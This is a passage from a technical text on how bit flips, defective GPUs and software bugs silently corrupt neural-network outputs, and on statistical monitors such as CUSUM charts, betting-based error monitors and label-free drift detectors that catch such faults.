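Most networks use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in binary. The common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction F. Together they represent the value

±(1 + F) × 2<sup>E − 127</sup>.

For 0.5, the fraction F is 0 and the stored exponent E is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the top bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, E becomes 254 and the value becomes 2<sup>127</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. If the lowest bit of the fraction flips instead, the value becomes 0.50000006 and the network's output hardly changes.

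A flipped bit can change a weight far less when the weight is stored as an 8-bit integer than when it is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Small devices often store weights as whole numbers from −128 to 127 and multiply them by a scale factor. With a factor of 0.01, the number 50 represents 0.5. Flipping its top bit gives −78, which represents −0.78. Two 16-bit floating-point formats are also common: float16, which has five exponent bits, and bfloat16, which has eight, like the 32-bit format.

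| Format | 0.5 after the worst single flip | 0.5 after the mildest single flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 0.50000006 |
| bfloat16 | 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 0.504 |
| float16 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | −0.78 | 0.51 |

Integer networks are also vulnerable to bit flips. The scale factor is often a floating-point number, and the chip usually adds up products in a 32-bit total, where a flip can cause a much larger error than in a small integer weight.

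Suppose the top exponent bit flips in one weight at the pumping station, changing it from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The weight multiplies the scaled room temperature, which is 0 at 20 °C, and the result goes through a ReLU. At 20.1 °C the scaled temperature is 0.02 and the ReLU passes on

0.02 × 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> = 3.4 × 10<sup>36</sup>.

If later layers use a high value here as a sign of a fault, every window triggers an alarm. At 19.9 °C the product is just as large but negative, so the ReLU outputs 0. The station might therefore send the operator constant alarms on warm afternoons and none at night, and an engineer would probably suspect the thermometer.

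Most bit flips do far less damage. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits at random in three language models on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task. The effect depended heavily on which bit flipped. With float16 numbers, one model answered 63 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly when the flip hit the top exponent bit, but at least 80 per cent when it hit any other bit. The models recovered best from flips in integers, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16.

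### An image classifier in a proton beam

The classifier that answered "bird" 39 times was running on a small Linux computer in a proton beam. Memon and colleagues removed the heat sink to expose the chip directly to the beam, and used protons at three energies. The computer's main memory had no error-correcting code. The network classified pictures in blocks of 100, drawn at random from ten that it had classified correctly before the test. Between blocks, the software reloaded the model and reconfigured the part of the chip that ran it.

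The team launched 92 blocks, of which 83 finished. Restarting the program was enough after two of the seven interruptions, and four needed a reboot or a board reset. In the seventh, the computer repeatedly failed to start while the beam was on, and recovered after the team turned off the beam and cycled the power.

Two other failures produced wrong answers without stopping the program. One block contained three wrong answers, in an unknown order. The other was the block that ended with 39 answers of "bird". These are the results of the checks on that block:

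| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Program running | Yes, with no error |
| Time between answers | 23–24 milliseconds, as usual |
| System log | No related message |
| Memory test before the pictures | Passed, but covered only 0.5 per cent of the memory |
| Voltages and currents before and after | Within the usual range |
| Answer compared with the correct category | Wrong from the 62nd picture onwards |

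The sequence of answers rules out three causes. The network was not reprocessing an old picture, because the pool contained no birds. The output had not frozen, because the last correct answer was "dog". If all the scores had become zero, the software would have picked the first category in its list, which was not "bird".

One possible remaining explanation is a corrupted constant in the last layer. This network used 16-bit fixed-point numbers, in which flipping the second-highest bit changes a value by 64. Such a flip in the constant added to the "bird" score could make "bird" outscore every other category, whatever the picture showed. A stuck arithmetic circuit or a fault that made the chip skip some of the network's layers could have a similar effect.

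The reload at the end of the block should have cleared a corrupted constant, but the next block failed to run, so it is unclear whether the reload fixed the problem. If the wrong answers and the failed block had the same cause, the damage was probably somewhere the reload did not reach, such as the operating system's memory.

The experiment has other limitations besides the order of the beams. The team has no record of the answers from 21 of the 83 finished blocks, so it may have missed other silent errors. A laptop monitored the computer through a single USB link, and a broken link would have looked like a crash. One interruption, in which the program ended without any message, could have been an ordinary software fault. The beam delivered about ten million protons per square centimetre per second, so the failure rates do not apply to a computer on the ground.

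### Why a watchdog misses wrong answers

A watchdog checks that a program is running and responding on time. It could have detected the interruptions and restarted the computer, but it could not have detected the 39 wrong answers, because the program was still responding on time when it gave them. A content check examines the answers themselves. Memon and colleagues could do this because they knew what was in every picture, but the operator of a live system usually does not know this.

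Some content checks work without that knowledge. Counting how often each category appears would have caught the first "bird", because there were no birds in the pool. This check would be weaker on a recycling belt where every category is possible. An operator can also run known-answer tests, which limit how long an error can last unnoticed. Memon and colleagues suggest both measures but did not test them.

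A check on the chosen category can miss changes in the scores behind it. Memon and colleagues cite an earlier neutron experiment with 5,985 runs of an image classifier. The computer crashed in 89 runs and chose a wrong category in 46, but in another 2,886 runs the scores changed without affecting the category. Those changes were harmless in the classifier, but a monitoring network that reports an anomaly score is more vulnerable because a small change can move the score across the alarm threshold.

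An operator can check generated text for repetition or improbable wording. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tested bit flips in the stored calculations that a language model reuses while generating text. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions led to fluent text that differed from the correct output, and checks for repetition or improbable wording cannot catch these errors. A checksum, a short number computed from the stored data, reveals the change.

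### How a faulty GPU changes numbers

A defect in a chip can corrupt one calculation after another, whereas a particle usually flips a bit once. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, studied permanent defects in a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. They simulated the GPU down to its individual logic gates. In each simulation, they forced one signal to stay at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the memory contents with those from a fault-free run. Over more than three million hours of computing, about 25,000 simulations ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a hang or an error that the hardware detected.

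The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values:

- 50.7 per cent were zero.
- 48.3 per cent were other ordinary numbers.
- 1.0 per cent were infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a special value that marks an invalid result.

Programs often check for infinity and NaN because they are easy to recognise, but the check would miss about 99 per cent of these wrong values. It might still catch more than 1 per cent of the faults, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and a single NaN among them is enough to reveal it.

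Zeros are hard to notice because a healthy ReLU network produces many of them. At the pumping station, a fault that zeroed the signs of a worn bearing could keep the anomaly score low, causing no alarms instead of too many. The share of zeros may be lower in service than in the simulation, where memory started out full of zeros and a result that the GPU failed to write therefore counted as a zero. In a running system, that memory might hold an old result instead.

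Among the other ordinary numbers, fewer than 40 per cent differed from the correct value in only one bit. Experiments that flip one bit at a time, like those of Huang and colleagues, therefore do not closely imitate a defective GPU. The flips were also more common in the low bits of the fraction than in the exponent, which is somewhat reassuring because exponent flips cause most of the damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during the training of a small language model and found that only exponent flips measurably affected its performance.

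Faults in the logic that schedules work often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, mostly by turning it into zeros. Faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted fewer values. Wrong values often appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, probably because a GPU processes data in groups of 32 and one bad circuit affects the same positions in each group. Errors at regular intervals in a network's internal values are therefore some reason to suspect the hardware.

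### How often silent corruption happens

Meta (2025) reports that silent data corruption now occurs at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices in its data centres. It gives an earlier figure of one per million for flips caused by effects such as radiation. Meta does not state the period that either figure covers. If the higher rate applied to the computers at 17 pumping stations, the probability that at least one was faulty would be

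1 − 0.999<sup>17</sup> = 1.7 per cent.

But Meta attributes the rise to the dense circuits of AI accelerators, so small industrial computers could have a different rate.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption while training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two for its Gemini models. Meta's count works out at one interruption per 144,000 GPU-days, or about 400 years of work by a single GPU. This average is misleading because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and because a few defective machines probably cause most of the errors.

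Ma and colleagues examined 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's hardware tests, and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy machine. Some of the faulty machines had passed earlier tests and deteriorated in use. The errors came irregularly, with long periods of correct results between bursts. On two machines, the errors peaked in the first few training steps, perhaps because starting the job put more load on the hardware. Comparing the results in detail slowed the machines down, which made the errors on one of them much rarer. Turning on extra logging to find such a fault may therefore stop the errors from appearing.

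Training error, the usual measure of progress, was also a poor guide to these faults. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the error curve on every faulty machine looked the same as on the healthy one, although the models' weights were slowly diverging from those on the healthy machine. In a later test, they adapted an existing model to six sets of questions. On one faulty machine, the training error jumped near the end of the run for one set, and the finished model got every question in that set wrong.

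A defective machine may cause few problems until the values it processes grow larger. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, describes a machine whose faulty arithmetic caused enormous training signals in one run. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the values inside those networks were smaller.

These results come from training, where errors can accumulate in the weights. In inference, an arithmetic error affects one answer unless it enters a recurrent state or the defect persists. Meta warns that a persistent fault in inference can affect thousands of users. It runs brief tests alongside normal work, which cover all its machines within days, but its slower system tests each machine only once in 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. If the station's computer were tested only on the slower schedule and became defective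 just after a test, it could produce up to about 5.2 million scores (60 days at 86,400 a day) before the next one.

### What protection catches and costs

The simplest protection for stored numbers is a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It reveals a single flip but not which bit flipped, and two flips cancel out. Error-correcting memory adds more bits, typically eight for every 64. The usual version corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but can miss three or more, as Altenbernd and colleagues explain. It also doesn't protect against arithmetic errors, because it stores a wrong result just as it would a correct one.

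Repeating the computation can also catch arithmetic errors. Running everything twice shows whether the results differ, and running it three times lets a majority vote choose the answer. The copies should run on different chips, since a permanent defect can produce the same wrong answer twice. Doubling the work is expensive in a data centre but may be practical at the pumping station. If scoring a one-second window takes 50 milliseconds, a second small computer could repeat every calculation and be busy only 5 per cent of the time.

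Repeating only part of the work takes less computation. Huang and colleagues had a language model generate the first token of its answer twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82 per cent of the injected faults that would have reduced accuracy, and made users wait 3.4 per cent longer for the first token. *TrainSDC* (2026) repeats one part of the calculation during training and adds a second check that needs less computation. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without faults. It detected 71 per cent of injected faults in one model and 63 per cent in another, but only 43 and 41 per cent when a fault affected ten values.

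Networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and software can check the result without repeating the multiplication. To check the product C = AB, the software adds up each row of B and multiplies A by those sums. The results should match the sums of the rows of C. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs about 3 × 4,096² operations compared with 4,096³ for the multiplication, or 0.07 per cent as many. The actual overhead is higher because the chip has to read the numbers again.

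With integers, the two answers should match exactly, so any difference indicates an error. Floating-point numbers need a tolerance for rounding, and the check can miss errors smaller than that tolerance. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set the tolerance for bfloat16 so that about one healthy multiplication in a million would raise a false alarm. The check then caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent, short of the 90 per cent target Khosla had set before collecting any data. It caught none of 600 flips in the lowest three fraction bits.

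Checks of this kind did worse on machines with real faults. Ma and colleagues tried one with 32-bit numbers on 15 such machines, and it regularly flagged errors on only one. Altenbernd and colleagues think the faults may have been outside the circuits that multiply matrices. Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect silent corruption reliably.

A matrix check can also miss a corrupted weight if the chip multiplies by it correctly. To catch this, the software can regularly compute a checksum of all the weights and compare it with a saved one. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead ran a stored test input through language models and compared the last layer's output with a saved copy, which also tests the chip's arithmetic. With a 200-token test input after every request, the method detected between 91 and 99.8 per cent of single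 bit flips in ten models and added 1 to 7.7 per cent to the running time. The best result came from a model with 8-bit integers. With a one-token input, the method detected less than half of the flips in every model. Most of the flips that the longer tests missed were in the lowest bits, where they had no meaningful effect on the models' predictions.

### Three software faults at Anthropic

Software faults can affect every machine that runs the same version, so repeating the calculation on a second chip may produce the same error. Anthropic, which runs language models for millions of users on three kinds of chip, described three bugs in September 2025 that show how hard such faults can be to find.

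The first bug began on 5 August, when some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. The share of the model's requests affected grew from 0.8 to 16 per cent after a change in traffic distribution. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people using Anthropic's programming tool during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

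The faulty server configuration on 25 August caused the second bug, which produced the Thai and Chinese characters. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, and also put obvious errors into computer code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug could remove the most likely token from consideration. To generate text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software discards the very unlikely tokens, then picks one of the rest at random according to their probabilities. To know which tokens to keep, it has to find the most likely ones, and it does this across many chips because the model is too large for one.

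The models calculated the probabilities in bfloat16, but part of the chip was built for 32-bit numbers. The compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, therefore converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. This could lose a token. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the text so far is "The valve is", and the model gives "open" a probability of 0.401 and "closed" 0.400.

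1. An operation that uses 32 bits can tell the two numbers apart and ranks "open" first.
2. Near 0.4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4004.
3. An operation that uses 16 bits therefore finds a tie and may rank "closed" first.
4. If the software takes first place from the 16-bit ranking and the other places from the 32-bit ranking, "closed" appears twice and "open" is missing.

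In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the software was set to always choose it, and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, its engineers released new code that dealt with the mismatch in precision, and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

This exposed a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests it returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been masking this for about eight months. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some operations to 32-bit precision, which slightly reduced efficiency.

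### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug appeared. Users had begun to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not investigate until towards the end of the month. The compiler bug was especially hard to track down because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour depended on whether debugging tools were on.

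Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because the models often recover from an isolated mistake. A rare fault is also hard to see in an average. Suppose a test has 500 questions, a healthy model answers 90 per cent correctly, and a misrouted request has only a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the expected score falls by

0.008 × 30 = 0.24 percentage points.

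Chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so the test would almost certainly miss the fault. At 16 per cent, the expected drop is 4.8 points, which is much easier to see, but the test questions must still go through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic distribution, which had seemed routine.

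An earlier fault at OpenAI was much easier to notice. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported that ChatGPT produced nonexistent words and incomplete sentences for hours in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug that made the software choose slightly wrong numbers when selecting tokens. The cause was low-level code that gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. OpenAI's status page listed the problem as identified seven minutes after announcing an investigation, and as resolved about seven and a half hours later.

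### What carries over to sensor networks

Both companies run language services, whose software picks tokens at random, so two different answers to the same question may both be normal. An anomaly detector on live sensor data usually has no such randomness, so replaying its input is more informative. A small station also has no traffic to distribute among thousands of servers.

Sensor networks depend on compilers, number formats and configuration files, and an update can change any of these without changing the weights. Such a change may be harmless. Suppose an update at the pumping station rounds every anomaly score to bfloat16 but leaves the alarm threshold at 3.72. The nearest values bfloat16 can represent are 3.71875 and 3.734375, so a score must now be above about 3.727 before rounding to raise an alarm. If healthy scores follow the bell curve, the expected number of false alarms falls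 from 8.6 to 8.4 a day. A classifier that scores two categories almost equally is more vulnerable, because the same rounding can change which one ranks first.

The masked bug is also relevant to small systems. If engineers at the station once added a rule that discards impossible scores, removing it during a later clean-up could expose errors it had hidden for years. A record of why they added the rule would help them test for those errors before removing it. Anthropic had millions of users who could complain about bad answers, but at a station with no staff, a fault that makes the scores slightly too low could go unnoticed until the pump breaks.

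## Detecting abnormal behaviour in a running system

An unstaffed pumping station has no users to report faults, so the operator needs software that monitors the neural network and raises an alert when its behaviour changes. The software has to balance speed against false alarms, because a small change takes time to distinguish from random variation.

### What a monitor can watch

Watching the inputs usually gives the earliest warning. At the station, a monitor could compare the past hour's vibration and temperature readings with the training data. It wouldn't need to know whether the pump was healthy. But it would miss a corrupted weight or a software bug, which can turn normal inputs into wrong outputs. It could also raise alerts about inputs that barely affect the output.

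A monitor can also read activations, the numbers that a network's layers pass to each other. These may reveal an unfamiliar combination of inputs even when each input looks normal on its own. But the meaning of the activations depends on the network's weights, so engineers have to record new reference values whenever they retrain the network.

A simple way to monitor the outputs is to count alerts or average the anomaly scores. This detects too many alerts, no alerts, or outputs that stop changing, whatever the cause, but it misses errors that cancel out. For example, if a recycling belt carries equal numbers of green and brown bottles and the network starts labelling each colour as the other, it still reports half of each.

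Engineers can directly check whether the network was right only after they learn the correct answer for an input, called its label. At the station, they might learn it months later, when a technician opens the pump, or they might never learn it. If the company replaces a bearing after an alert, nobody finds out how long the old one would have lasted. Naveed and colleagues explain that engineers therefore often use changes in the inputs and outputs as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

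### Changed data and worse answers

Detecting changes in the data is an imperfect substitute for measuring a network's accuracy, because many changes do no harm. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for harmful changes in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a recurrent network to predict, once a day, whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. Checking a prediction could therefore take two weeks, but their monitor did not need the outcomes. It compared the network's outputs for two groups of patients, such as earlier and later ones, and tested whether chance could explain the difference.

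In February 2015, two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, the monitor detected changes in the numbers of BNP tests (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots). These changes lowered the network's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases by 12 percentage points. The BNP change also lowered it by 26 points for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

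The preprocessing may explain part of this. It filled each gap with the patient's previous result, or the next one if there was none, so fewer tests meant more filled-in values.

A long comparison period can also dilute a short disturbance so much that it goes undetected. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

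### Adding up small deviations

The station's alarm threshold applies to one score at a time, which makes it slow to reveal a small but lasting change. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from many readings:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

Here z(t) is how far the latest reading lies above its healthy average, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted from each z(t) before it is added to the sum S. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a level h. With k = 0.5, z values of 1.2, 0.3, 2.0 and 1.5 take S from 0 to 0.7, 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0. During healthy operation z averages 0, so subtracting the allowance tends to bring S back down. If the average rises to 1, S grows by about 0.5 per reading.

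For independent, normally distributed readings, k = 0.5 and h = 5 give a false alarm about every 940 readings and detect a rise of one standard deviation after about ten readings. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives 465 readings between false alarms for the same settings, because its chart also raises alarms for falls.

At one reading a second, 940 readings last less than 16 minutes, so the station would have 92 false alarms a day. Raising h makes them much rarer. For k = 0.5, good approximations are

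readings between false alarms ≈ 2(e<sup>h + 1.17</sup> − h − 2.17),

readings needed to catch a rise of 1 ≈ 2(h + 0.17).

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Limiting false alarms to one a month requires an h of about 12.9, which gives a delay of about 26 seconds. The table compares this with a threshold on single scores with the same false alarm rate.

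| Average time between false alarms | CUSUM level h | CUSUM delay | Threshold on single scores | Delay with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 5.0 | 10 seconds | 3.07 | 52 seconds |
| 2 hours 47 minutes | 7.4 | 15 seconds | 3.72 | 5 minutes |
| 30 days | 12.9 | 26 seconds | 4.94 | 6.9 hours |

The CUSUM has no such advantage when the change is large. If the scores jump by five standard deviations, the first shifted score exceeds the station's usual threshold of 3.72 nine times out of ten, while the CUSUM in the same row of the table needs about two readings to detect the change.

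Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance, k, to half the change that engineers want to detect, which gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. With k = 0.5 and one false alarm a month, a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation takes two and a half hours to detect. Reducing k to 0.125 and raising h to 44 cuts that delay to five and a half minutes with the same rate of false alarms, but a rise of one standard deviation then takes 51 seconds to detect instead of 26.

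A second CUSUM with the sign of z reversed detects falls in the monitored reading. These falls can hide genuine faults. Neither CUSUM identifies the cause of a change. If the reading is the anomaly score, a rise could come from a fault in the network or from a pump that is wearing out.

### Why correlated readings break these figures

Sensor readings taken a second apart are rarely independent. A gust of wind or a passing lorry affects several in a row, so the CUSUM counts the same disturbance several times.

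If the station's score changes only every four seconds, each value appears four times and every deviation moves the sum four times as far. This has the same effect as dividing h by four. With h = 12.9, the average time between false alarms falls from a month to about ten minutes, although the scores still follow the same bell curve. Using only every fourth score, with h = 11.5, brings the average back to a month but raises the detection delay from 26 to about 94 seconds.

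Real readings usually lie somewhere between complete independence and exact repetition. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) calculates that the effect can be large when each reading depends partly on the previous one. Discarding readings is not always the best response. According to *Influence of the sampling interval, decision limit and autocorrelation*, sampling more often while raising h can considerably reduce false alarms without delaying genuine ones, even if the faster readings are moderately correlated. For a real station, it is probably safest to run the CUSUM on several months of recorded healthy data and choose h based on the false alarms that occur.

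### Betting on errors

A different kind of monitor watches the error rate itself, when labels are available. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the network makes more errors than the operator tolerates. After each label, the stake M changes to

M(t) = M(t−1) × (1 + λ(x(t) − ε)).

Here x is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ε is the tolerated error rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing x. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

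On the recycling belt, suppose a worker checks one random bottle an hour and the company tolerates 10 per cent errors. With λ = 2, a right answer multiplies the stake by 0.8 and a wrong one multiplies it by 2.8. If exactly 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, the average factor is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1,

so the gambler gains nothing on average. With δ = 0.1, the alarm comes when the stake reaches 10, which takes three errors in a row from the starting stake. If the error rate rises to 40 per cent, the alarm comes after about ten checks on average.

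The bound on false alarms follows from the average factor. As long as the error rate stays within the limit, the stake cannot grow on average, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. If it had more than a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 10, a gambler who stopped at that moment would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible. Therefore

P(M(t) ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ.

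This is Ville's inequality, and it means an operator can check the stake after every label, for years if necessary, without raising the risk of a false alarm above δ. By contrast, an ordinary test with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, repeated on new data every hour, would almost certainly raise one within a few days.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) built a monitor on this principle in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. Their proof covers any kind of distribution shift and does not assume independent readings. It assumes only that the expected error, given everything observed so far, stays within ε. A cluster of related errors can temporarily push that expectation above ε even when the long-term average is acceptable, and an alarm during such a cluster does not count as false.

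The size of the bet determines how quickly the monitor reacts. On the recycling belt, the monitor needs about 100 checks to detect an error rate of 20 per cent with λ = 2, but about 60 with λ = 1.1. A fixed bet also shrinks the stake while the network works well. After 100 correct answers in a row with λ = 2, the stake has fallen to two ten-billionths of its starting value, and the monitor then needs about 90 checks to detect an error rate of 40 per cent instead of ten. Timans and colleagues therefore calculate each bet from recent errors. They bet nothing while the recent average error is within the limit, and increase the bet as the average rises above it.

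The betting monitor was tested on images with a growing share of outliers, on satellite photographs from later years than the training data, and on about 12,000 records from a naval gas turbine with a slowly deteriorating compressor. Both ε and δ were 0.1. The monitor was slower than a simple running average of the errors, which raised too many false alarms, but it was the fastest of the methods with a guarantee. The turbine model was a collection of decision trees trained on data from the healthy compressor, but the monitor works the same way for a neural network because it uses only the model's errors.

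The method needs a label at every step, which an unstaffed station can't provide. The researchers had the true labels immediately, so their delays do not include the time a technician would need to determine them.

### When labels are scarce

One way to manage with fewer labels is to let a second model supply provisional ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, count how often the monitored network disagrees with the second model, then use a few true labels to correct the result. Suppose the two disagree on 8 per cent of the unlabelled items. On the labelled ones they disagree on 6 per cent, but the network is actually wrong on 9 per cent. The estimated error rate is then

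8 + (9 − 6) = 11 per cent.

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. A better second model makes the estimate less variable, so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner. The bound on false alarms holds regardless of the second model's quality, but it assumes that the items at each step are independent random samples.

In the main experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures. At each step the monitor had one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error passed the limit at step 600, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A version with only the labelled pictures raised an alarm at about step 800, and one with only the unlabelled pictures raised none during the test. The second experiment used a language model that answered questions. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about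 step 500 with the provisional labels and 530 without them.

These gains are modest. If a technician supplied one label a day, the delay in the image experiment would fall from 200 days to 160. The monitors allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25 per cent, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

Part of the delay arises because Zhang and colleagues monitor the average error rate since the start. If a network has an error rate of 5 per cent for a year and then 25 per cent, this average takes about four months to pass 10 per cent. Monitoring this average suits an operator who wants to detect a lasting decline and ignore brief ones, but it is too slow for one who needs to stop a machine quickly.

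Monitoring with no labels at all requires stronger assumptions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M, which measures how much slightly different versions of a network disagree. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers train the network so that its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set.
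2. They take many small batches of ordinary data that they kept out of training. For each batch, the software draws several sets of answers from the plausible scores and records the largest share that differs from the network's usual answers.
3. In service, it repeats the measurement on each new batch, and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90 per cent of the ordinary batches.

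The method is based on the idea that inputs on which a network performs badly are often those where equally plausible versions of it would give different answers. If this holds, harmless changes leave the disagreement low and harmful ones raise it. The proven guarantees of this kind rely on assumptions about the shift and the correct answers. The method cannot detect a concept shift in which the inputs stay the same, because the versions then agree as much as before.

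Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a new collection of everyday pictures, and tissue images from different hospitals. The table shows the share of harmful shifts detected by D3M and by Detectron, an earlier method that also relies on disagreement.

| Data | D3M, 10 samples | D3M, 50 samples | Detectron, 10 samples | Detectron, 50 samples |
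|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| Everyday pictures | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Each method was ahead in three of these six comparisons, and Detectron was ahead on all three kinds of data with 20 samples. But Detectron has to keep the training data and retrain networks during monitoring, which would be difficult on a small computer at a remote site. D3M's results varied widely. On the heart-disease records with 50 samples, the standard deviation across ten repetitions was 33 percentage points, so an operator could easily end up with a monitor much worse than the average.

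The researchers also tested D3M on hospital patients. A network trained on records from before 2018 remained about as accurate on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a network on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with progressively more older patients, accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected the change. A monitor that checks only the inputs can't distinguish changes that reduce accuracy from those that don't.

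In the tests in the table, D3M could raise a false alarm on up to 10 per cent of ordinary batches. With one batch a day, that is up to one false alarm every ten days on average. If the pumping station instead tested every 50 scores as they arrived, it would test 1,728 batches a day. It could then have up to 173 false alarms a day, so a test that works well as an occasional check may be unusable for continuous monitoring.

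### Waiting for a window to fill

Monitors that compare groups of readings can't respond until a group is complete. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) measured how well three free software packages balance collecting enough readings against responding quickly. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. The change in images reduced the smallest classifier's accuracy from 98 per cent on the original collection to 84 per cent on one of the new ones.

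Two of the packages, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 new images with the training collection. Larger windows generally made the shift easier to detect, but the choice of test mattered too. One test in Alibi-Detect had a high detection rate even with 16 images, while one in NannyML detected few shifts with small windows. The detection rate counts only windows of new images, so it does not measure false alarms on familiar ones.

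The third package, PyTorch-OOD, evaluated each image separately. Its methods took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image but were much less accurate, with an AUROC between 71 and 77 per cent, where 50 per cent is equivalent to guessing. When set to classify 95 per cent of one group of images correctly, they misclassified 83 to 88 per cent of the other group, so an operator who acted on every result would make many mistakes.

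The times measured for the window tests don't include collecting the images. A drone that takes 30 images a second fills a window of 64 in about two seconds, but the pumping station, with one reading a second, needs 64 seconds. At the station, this wait would matter far more than the speed of the software. On a fast drone, computing time could matter as well, and the same statistical test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML.

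A system can combine the two approaches. It can slow the machine down or ask for confirmation when a quick check flags an input, and call an engineer when a window test detects a problem. The less accurate check would then trigger the less disruptive response, though Almansour and Tonguz did not test this combination.

### Monitors that keep learning

A monitor can become out of date. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in robots whose policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor reads the policy's activations and predicts whether the current attempt at a task will fail. After each attempt, it uses the outcome to adjust only its last layer, and a penalty keeps that layer close to its original weights.

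One study replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms with four different policies. Partway through, the task and the policy's weights changed without any signal to the monitor. After the change, a monitor with fixed weights had an average AUROC of 0.536, and the learning monitor reached 0.656. Guessing would give 0.5.

During the first ten attempts after a change, the learning monitor and the fixed one both scored about 0.53, and the learning monitor did better only later. Before any change, it scored 0.56, below the fixed monitor's 0.62. Most operators also know when they give a robot a new task, and could retrain the monitor then. Continuous learning has a much smaller advantage over a monitor retrained at exactly the right moment, which scored 0.613.

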